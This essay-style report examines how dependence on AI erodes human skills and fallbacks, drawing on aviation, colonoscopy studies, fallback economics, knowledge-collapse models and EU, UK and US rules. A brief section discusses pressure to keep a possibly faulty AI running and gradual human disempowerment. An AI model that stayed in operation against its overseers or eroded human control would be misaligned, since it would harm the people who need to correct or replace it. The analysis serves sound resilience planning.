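The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People then face the hardest situations with little recent practice, and after years of watching, a once-skilled operator may no longer be skilled.

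Bainbridge also noticed that early automated plants worked well partly because their operators had learned the job by hand, which the next generation would not have done. The doctor with fifteen years of unaided practice differs in the same way from the one who qualified last year. Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual control and training in simulators. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

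The best-known test of her argument involved airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. Even those who said they rarely practised could still control the aircraft and read the instruments well. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. If the same is true elsewhere, AI is harder to work without than the autopilot, because it mostly takes over tasks like these.

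In 2009 an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had switched off, and the crew had put the aircraft into a stall. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission on AI and thinking, uses the crash as an example of skills that eroded through reliance on automation. That is only partly right, because the French investigators found that the co-pilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

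The investigators recommended training in manual flying at high altitude, and in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand more often in normal operations. Pilots must also pass regular simulator checks. Flying is very safe despite heavy automation, so people can evidently depend on a machine for most of a job and still be able to do it themselves.

Adapting pilots' simulator checks for people who work with AI would take effort. Most of the emergencies a pilot might face can be listed and reproduced in a simulator, but nobody has a similar list for lawyers or software engineers. A regulator can also ground a pilot who fails a check, while most office workers don't need a licence to do their jobs. But people in many jobs could manage with rustier skills than pilots can. A pilot may have seconds to react, whereas a lawyer usually has days and can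 look things up.

If the Polish result is real, occasional practice without AI may not be enough to maintain skill. The 19 doctors in the study each did about 34 examinations without AI in the three months after it was introduced, and their detection rate still fell. Doctors may need to work unaided more often, or get feedback on what they miss when they do.

Training a novice takes longer still. Pedersen and colleagues cite research estimating that a trainee needs 325 examinations to detect adenomas adequately in male patients and 539 in female patients. At ten examinations a week, all on patients of one sex, that would take about seven months for male patients or a year for female patients. AI may speed this up. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at six doctors' independent work and concluded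 that training with AI had improved it. The evidence is weak at most, because the study was so small and did not assign doctors at random.

### No long test of a whole organisation

Nobody has measured what happens when an entire organisation loses its AI for months. The Italian studies cover days, and the experiments on fractions and programming took about an hour or less. The colonoscopy studies are longer, but the doctors lost help with only one task while the rest of the hospital ran as usual. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of how individual knowledge workers experience losing a language model.

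In all these cases, people who got stuck could turn to someone who was not. If a whole company lost its AI, an accountant who needed help from the IT department would find its staff struggling too. The radiology example assumed that doctors spent the same 30 hours a week on scans with and without AI. They might have less time without it, because they would also have to write letters and plan rotas, which AI used to do.

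The studies also tested weaker AI than organisations now use. Shen and Tamkin tested an assistant that could answer questions and write code in a chat window. They expect tools that act on their own to reduce learning further, because users no longer have to think about what to ask. We also don't know how quickly experts would recover their skills or how soon a team could train its novices.

A company could test some of this by switching off AI for a month in half of its branches, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest. It would have to count errors as well as output, and start with work that could safely be late. It would also have to cut access completely, since a ban might not be enough. When Shen and Tamkin told participants in an early trial not to use AI, about a third used it anyway, and a quarter still did after a stricter warning.

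Such a test would probably make withdrawing the AI look easier than it is, because the branches would know it was coming back. They could leave the difficult jobs until the end of the month, much as the developers in METR's study held back theirs.

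## Why fallbacks disappear and what it costs to keep them

Spare staff, a second approved AI model and drills without AI all cost money even in years when nobody needs them. Kaminov expects organisations to eventually stop paying for them. He argues that the better AI works, the more irrational it looks to keep people who could do the same job. He calls this the "aligned AI paradox", because a safe and dependable AI makes dangerous dependence more likely.

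A country can lose its fallbacks without anyone deciding that it should. In Kaminov's examples, one organisation cuts its analysts because AI does the routine analysis. Another stops writing documentation that people can read because its coding agent can interpret the software directly. Universities redesign their courses on the assumption that students will always have AI. Each choice may be sensible for whoever makes it. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class overdependence as a systemic risk, which can arise even if no AI system behaves badly.

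### What a firm saves and what everyone loses

Suppose a fallback costs a firm 1 million euros a year, and there is a 2% chance each year of a long withdrawal of its AI service. Without the fallback, the firm would lose 30 million in a withdrawal, an expected loss of 0.6 million a year. It therefore drops the fallback and saves 0.4 million a year on average. But its customers, suppliers and neighbours would lose another 50 million. The combined loss of 80 million has an expected value of 1.6 million a year, which is more than the fallback costs, so it was worth keeping.

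The firm and everyone else disagree only over a certain range of probabilities:

| Yearly chance of a long withdrawal | Firm's expected loss | Everyone's expected loss | Does the firm keep the fallback? | Is it worth keeping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 million | 0.8 million | No | No |
| 2% | 0.6 million | 1.6 million | No | Yes |
| 3% | 0.9 million | 2.4 million | No | Yes |
| 4% | 1.2 million | 3.2 million | Yes | Yes |

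Between 1.25% and about 3.3%, the firm drops a fallback that is worth its cost. Below 1.25%, dropping it is right for everybody, and a rule forcing the firm to keep it would waste money.

The table assumes that the fallback always works. If it prevented only 60% of the loss, it would save everyone combined 0.96 million a year at the 2% risk but cost 1 million, so the firm would be right to drop it. Testing can therefore determine whether a fallback is worth having, and it adds to the fallback's cost.

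By the same calculation, Kaminov's paradox is partly sensible. If better AI halves the chance of a long withdrawal from 2% to 1%, everyone's expected loss falls to 0.8 million and the reserve is wasteful. But the loss from a withdrawal may grow in the meantime. If the firm hands over so much more work that a withdrawal would cost everyone 200 million, the expected loss is 2 million a year even at 1%.

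Good daily service is also weak evidence that an AI system won't be withdrawn. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 because of a government order, not because it had broken down. A firm also learns little about the risk from ten years without a withdrawal, since at a yearly risk of 2% it would have an 82% chance of seeing none.

A firm's fallback also depends on other firms keeping theirs. A hospital that lays off its radiologists can hire replacements in an emergency, as long as other hospitals still employ and train them. If every hospital makes the same cut, there is nobody to hire, so each stands to lose more because of what the others did.

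A government could pay the firm a little over 0.4 million a year to keep its fallback, or make it liable for the 50 million that others would lose. Liability works badly for rare disasters, because a bankrupt firm pays only part of what it owes. A subsidy requires the government to know the risk and the size of the loss, and the firm has a reason to exaggerate both. Nobody has measured the yearly chance of a long AI withdrawal, so the 2% here is only an illustration, and a real policy would have to start from a guess.

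### Walking in a city built for cars

In the worked example, the firm could have kept its fallback by paying for it. Sometimes a technology changes its surroundings so much that paying is no longer enough. The social critic Ivan Illich called this a *radical monopoly* in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). An ordinary monopoly exists when one company controls the supply of a product, but people may still have alternatives. If one company sold all the soft drinks in a small country, thirsty people could still drink water. Illich used "radical monopoly" for the dominance of a whole type of product, whoever makes it. In his standard example, a city spreads out to suit drivers until shops and jobs are too far away to reach on foot, so residents can no longer rely on walking as a substitute for driving.

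An ordinary monopoly makes a product hard to replace with a competitor's, while a radical monopoly makes that whole kind of product hard to bypass. Dozens of car companies can compete in a city where nobody can manage without a car. AI could likewise hold a radical monopoly over some kinds of work even if customers could switch between ten excellent providers, and competition law would not address it.

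Recruitment shows how this might happen. Suppose an employer used to receive 100 applications for each job, and a recruiter read each one in five minutes, which took about eight hours in total. Now applicants use AI to write their letters, and the employer receives 2,000. Reading them all would take 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. The recruiter is as skilled as ever, but she can't go back to reading every application herself because there are now too many. Butler made the same point about machines and population, but over a much longer timescale.

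For some tasks, losing AI can be easier for an organisation if everyone else loses it too. If only the employer lost its AI, it would still have to deal with the 2,000 applications, whereas a general loss would mean applicants had to write their own letters again, so fewer applications would arrive.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that people who avoid AI will also miss more of public life as more discussion, entertainment and social contact passes through it. The paper compares this to how people already need lawyers to deal with the courts. It argues that if AI also came to draft and interpret most laws, the rules might become too complicated for citizens to follow without AI.

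Illich's idea can be overstated, because a radical monopoly can be undone. Dutch cities had made a good deal of room for cars by the 1970s, but later gave much of it back to bicycles. Such a reversal takes decades of building and a public that wants the change, so it is too slow to help someone who suddenly loses the technology.

### Jobs that nobody trains for

People may stop maintaining a skill before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this *anticipatory disinvestment*. If a student expects AI to read scans within ten years, she has less reason to spend years learning to do it, and a hospital has less reason to pay for her training. The resulting shortage of radiologists gives the hospital a reason to buy AI, so expecting AI to take over the work helps to make it happen.

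Competition also pushes companies to drop their fallbacks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that hand decisions to AI will outcompete those that keep strict human oversight. In the worked example, a rival that drops its fallback saves 1 million a year and can use the money to cut its prices. A manager who knows the fallback is good for the country may still have to drop it, because the customers who would benefit from it are buying from a cheaper rival.

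Both claims are based on incentives, not measurements, and incentives don't always determine what happens. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Hospitals kept training them, and the profession survived. Firms also hold some reserves that bring no profit in a normal year, such as sprinklers and spare generators, often because a law or an insurer requires them.

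### Knowledge that people stop adding to

Even if every firm kept its staff, people could stop adding to shared knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which this happens. The working paper has not been peer reviewed and contains no data on AI use.

In the model, each person needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. Knowing the symptoms is useless to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. Effort produces both kinds of knowledge, so a doctor who puzzles over a hard case helps her patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. Because she is rewarded only for helping the patient, she makes less effort than would be best for everyone, even without AI.

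AI then arrives and gives good advice about particular cases. In the basic version it adds nothing to general knowledge, which slowly goes out of date as the world changes. The stock of general knowledge follows the rule

$$\frac{1}{X_{\text{next}}} = \frac{1}{X + E} + D$$

where X is how precise general knowledge is now, E is what people's effort adds and D is how fast the world changes. With made-up values of 5 for X, 5 for E and 0.1 for D, the right-hand side is 1/10 + 0.1, or 0.2, so X stays at 5. If AI halved people's effort and it then stayed at that level, X would gradually sink to about 3.9.

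But effort would not stay there. The less general knowledge there is, the less anyone gains by studying a particular case, so people make still less effort and X falls further. Whether the decline stops depends on how sharply people respond. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this by the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% drop in the reward cuts effort by about a third.

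If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at a lower level but does not vanish as long as the AI's accuracy is limited. If it is above 4, a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses all of it. Once the AI's accuracy passes a certain threshold, the society loses all its general knowledge no matter how much it starts with. Under a mild technical condition, more accurate AI makes people better off up to a point and worse off beyond it, whether the elasticity is above or below 4.

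In the same model, people who lost the AI or gave it up would have more reason to learn. General knowledge would then recover by itself if the elasticity is below 4, but above 4 it would recover only if enough of it was left when the AI went. Otherwise it would keep shrinking even without the AI, and bypassing AI would become harder every year. According to a summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues favour a temporary moratorium on AI of this kind, to rebuild general knowledge above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. The moratorium would have to begin while enough knowledge was left for it to recover.

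In the most thorough reply, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the argument depends. They expect it to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose licences, reputations and legal liability give them reasons to keep learning, and higher in work that nobody checks. They also doubt that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. The AI system AlphaFold has predicted the structures of many proteins, and any biologist can use the results.

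Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated that objection. In an extension of their model, AI generates useful data of its own, so a collapse leaves some general knowledge instead of none. The other results hold as long as the AI's data can't fully replace human learning, which is the assumption in dispute.

Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the generations in the model are identical and never overlap. In real societies, older people who learned their trade before AI can still teach it, which should slow a collapse. But as Bainbridge noticed in early automated plants, this protection lasts only while those people are around.

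The best evidence for the mechanism is from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite research which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The figures don't show whether programmers are learning less from one another or having the same discussions in private chats and company documents.

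A cap on accuracy would be very hard to enforce. Kallel and El Louadi note that no company wants to make its own product worse, and that governments would struggle to check on each other. Kallel and El Louadi prefer the model's other remedy, better collection and sharing of what people learn. In the model, this always makes people better off and makes a collapse less likely. It also helps preserve a fallback, since engineers who lose their AI will need the write-ups that other engineers published. There is also a reason to keep the collections varied. Using a companion model, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing several specialised systems with a single global one makes people worse at learning about at least one subject.

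### An AI that is too costly to switch off

So far the danger has been that AI goes away. People who have no fallback face another danger if the AI stays and turns out to be faulty. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation can have the legal right and the technical means to stop a system and still be under strong pressure to keep it running. They offer no data, but the logic is simple enough to put in numbers. It makes sense to switch off a suspect system when

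$$p \times H > C$$

where p is the chance that it is faulty, H is the harm it would do if it is faulty and stays on, and C is the cost of switching it off.

Suppose a bank uses AI to spot fraudulent payments, and criminals will steal 10 million euros if the AI is faulty and the bank leaves it on. If trained staff are ready to take over, switching the AI off costs 0.5 million, so the bank should do so as soon as it thinks there is a 5% chance of a fault. Without that fallback, the bank would have to freeze payments at a cost of 6 million, so it should leave the AI on until the chance reaches 60%, which can mean using an AI that is more likely than not to be faulty.

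The Pentagon's slow break with Anthropic is a partial example. The Pentagon worried more about the supplier than about a fault in the model, but it could not stop using Claude at once, partly because it had no approved replacement on classified networks.

The pressure to keep a faulty AI running is strongest where stopping is dangerous, as in intensive care or power grid control. It is weaker in aviation, where aircraft can wait safely on the ground.

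A fallback lowers C only if it doesn't share the fault of the system it replaces. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that extra copies of a hazardous system can make it harder to stop. A second model from another company is better than a copy, although the most capable models tend to make similar mistakes. Staff who can do the work by hand are better still for this purpose.

Kulveit and colleagues worry about a slower process, in which AI keeps working and people gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state because neither depends on them any more. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, observes that they assume uninterrupted AI progress, whereas Kaminov's shock begins with an interruption. The same reserve of skilled people would help in both cases, because it would let a society survive the loss of its AI and let people refuse what the AI recommends.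 Kaminov lists that ability to refuse among the marks of a society that controls its own thinking.

### A week, a month and a year without AI

Kaminov proposes testing how much of this reserve is left by asking whether an organisation could continue its essential work if it lost its most capable AI systems for a week, a month or a year. The work could be slower than usual, but it must be done "safely and intelligibly".

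Suppose half of the 1,000 weekly scans in the radiology department described earlier are urgent. Without AI, the eight doctors can read 720 scans a week, or 540 if only six of them can safely work unaided.

| Time without AI | Unread scans, eight doctors | Unread scans, six doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 280 | 460 |
| Four weeks | 1,120 | 1,840 |
| One year | 14,560 | 23,920 |

The department passes the one-week test even with only six doctors who can work without AI, since they can read all 500 urgent scans and postpone most of the rest. After four weeks, nearly two weeks' worth of scans are waiting, and some patients whose scans were not urgent have become urgent cases. The department fails over a year because most routine scans would never be read. To keep up, it would need twelve doctors who can work without AI.

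Keeping six extra radiologists for an event that may never happen would be wasteful. The hospital could instead estimate how long it would take to bring in another model, subtract the notice it is likely to get, and make sure its staff can work without AI for the remaining time. If it has already approved a second model, that might be a few days. The hospital would face a full year without AI only if all advanced AI became unavailable, including open-weight models it could run itself. A single hospital can reasonably leave that case to the government.

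Kaminov wants hospitals, utilities, banks and governments to hold regular withdrawal exercises, in which they work without their strongest AI tools to find out where losing them would be unsafe. The radiology department could easily manage one such day a month. It normally reads 200 scans a day and would read 144 without AI. Reading the remaining 56 would take about 11 hours with the AI back on, and the eight doctors have 40 spare hours a week between them. If the hospital had cut the department to seven doctors, they would have only 10 spare hours and would need more than a week to catch up. Exercises are therefore easiest for organisations that still have spare staff time, which are also the ones that need them least.

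The strongest argument against such exercises is that, if AI finds tumours that doctors miss, patients scanned during the exercise get worse care for the benefit of people in some future emergency. The hospital could avoid this by having doctors read each scan unaided first and then letting the AI check it. That would keep the doctors in practice, as manual flying does for pilots, without putting patients at risk. It would not show whether the department could still find its records or plan its rota with the AI switched off, so the hospital would have to test those separately.

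An exercise also can't last a year. A hospital can run one for a week, and perhaps for a month in a single department, but for a year it has to rely on calculations like the ones above. Those calculations leave out tired staff, resignations and suppliers' own problems.

Kaminov's other proposals also have running costs. He wants critical sectors to report which functions they can no longer perform without AI, and he wants AI-written code and procedures to stay readable to qualified people. Reporting is fairly cheap, though managers may not know which functions those are. Keeping code readable is more expensive because somebody has to read it, and much of what firms save with coding agents comes from skipping that work.

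In TechRadar's *How to build enterprise resilience in the face of growing AI risk*, an executive at a company that sells resilience software argues that firms can handle AI failures with familiar methods, even if the failures are new. The executive recommends that firms map what depends on AI, check whether a backup model would work, and prepare manual procedures where it would not. The company profits when firms take this advice, but the advice is sound for the loss of one provider. It does not address cases where withdrawing the AI would hurt other people more than the firm, which then has too little reason to prepare.

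### Rules on suppliers and on skills

Several governments already have rules or guidance that bear on fallbacks. None was written mainly to protect people from losing AI.

| Measure | Status | Fallback it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding on financial firms since 17 January 2025 | Replacement |
| EU Data Act | Binding since 12 September 2025 | Replacement |
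| UK regime for critical third parties | In force since 1 January 2025, but no supplier designated by January 2026 | Repair |
| Guidance by the US agency CISA and partners | Voluntary, published in December 2025 | Bypass |

DORA requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit plan for every outside computing service that supports a critical function. The plan has to set out how the firm would move the work to another provider or take it back in-house, and the firm has to test it. When European supervisors decide which suppliers are critical enough to oversee directly, they also consider whether real alternatives exist and how hard it would be to move data and work to them. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

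Financial firms pay most of the cost of these plans, which includes tests, lawyers and sometimes a second contract, and the burden is heavier for small banks than for large ones. A more basic objection is that DORA deals with suppliers one at a time. A bank can satisfy it with a plan to move from one AI model to another, even if no one at the bank could do the work without AI. In Illich's terms, checking for substitutability detects an ordinary monopoly but not a radical one. The supervisors also have no power over a foreign government that orders a provider to stop service.

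The Data Act makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud service. A provider can demand no more than two months' notice, and it normally has to complete the move within 30 days after that. From 12 January 2027 it may no longer charge for switching. Lawmakers wrote these rules for cloud computing, but the rules probably also cover many AI services that run on a provider's computers. Customers can take their own data, while providers may hold back trade secrets. A firm could therefore expect to keep its prompts and the AI's answers, but probably not the weights of a model it had fine-tuned.

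Providers bear the cost first and may pass it on in higher prices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter switching rules for custom-made services and for smaller providers under older contracts. The Act is most useful to customers who choose to leave. A right to an orderly move is worth much less when the provider goes bankrupt or a government gives it five hours to shut a model down. The Act also doesn't speed up the approval of the new system.

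The British regime concentrates on the supplier. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators can then require the company to map its dependencies, test how it would handle a serious disruption and plan for the end of a service. This should make failures rarer and repairs faster, much as regulation does for electricity. But the rules bind only designated companies, and in January 2026, a year after they took effect, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that no company had been designated. It urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year. One argument for caution is that banks may treat designation as a state guarantee and spend less on their own fallbacks.

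Of the four, only the guidance of December 2025 makes human skill one of its main concerns. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote it with Australian, British, German and other partners under the title *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and production lines. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They advise operators to keep people in charge of important decisions and to design systems that fail safely.

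A waterworks that followed this advice might have to operate manually for a few days a year and pay engineers it does not strictly need on an ordinary day. Manual control is more dangerous than automatic control for very fast processes, as the Iberian blackout showed, but operators can practise restarting a plant by hand without running it that way every day. The larger weakness is that the guidance is voluntary. It may persuade a firm that had overlooked the risk, but it does not change the incentive for a firm that has calculated it would save 0.4 million a year by dropping its fallback.
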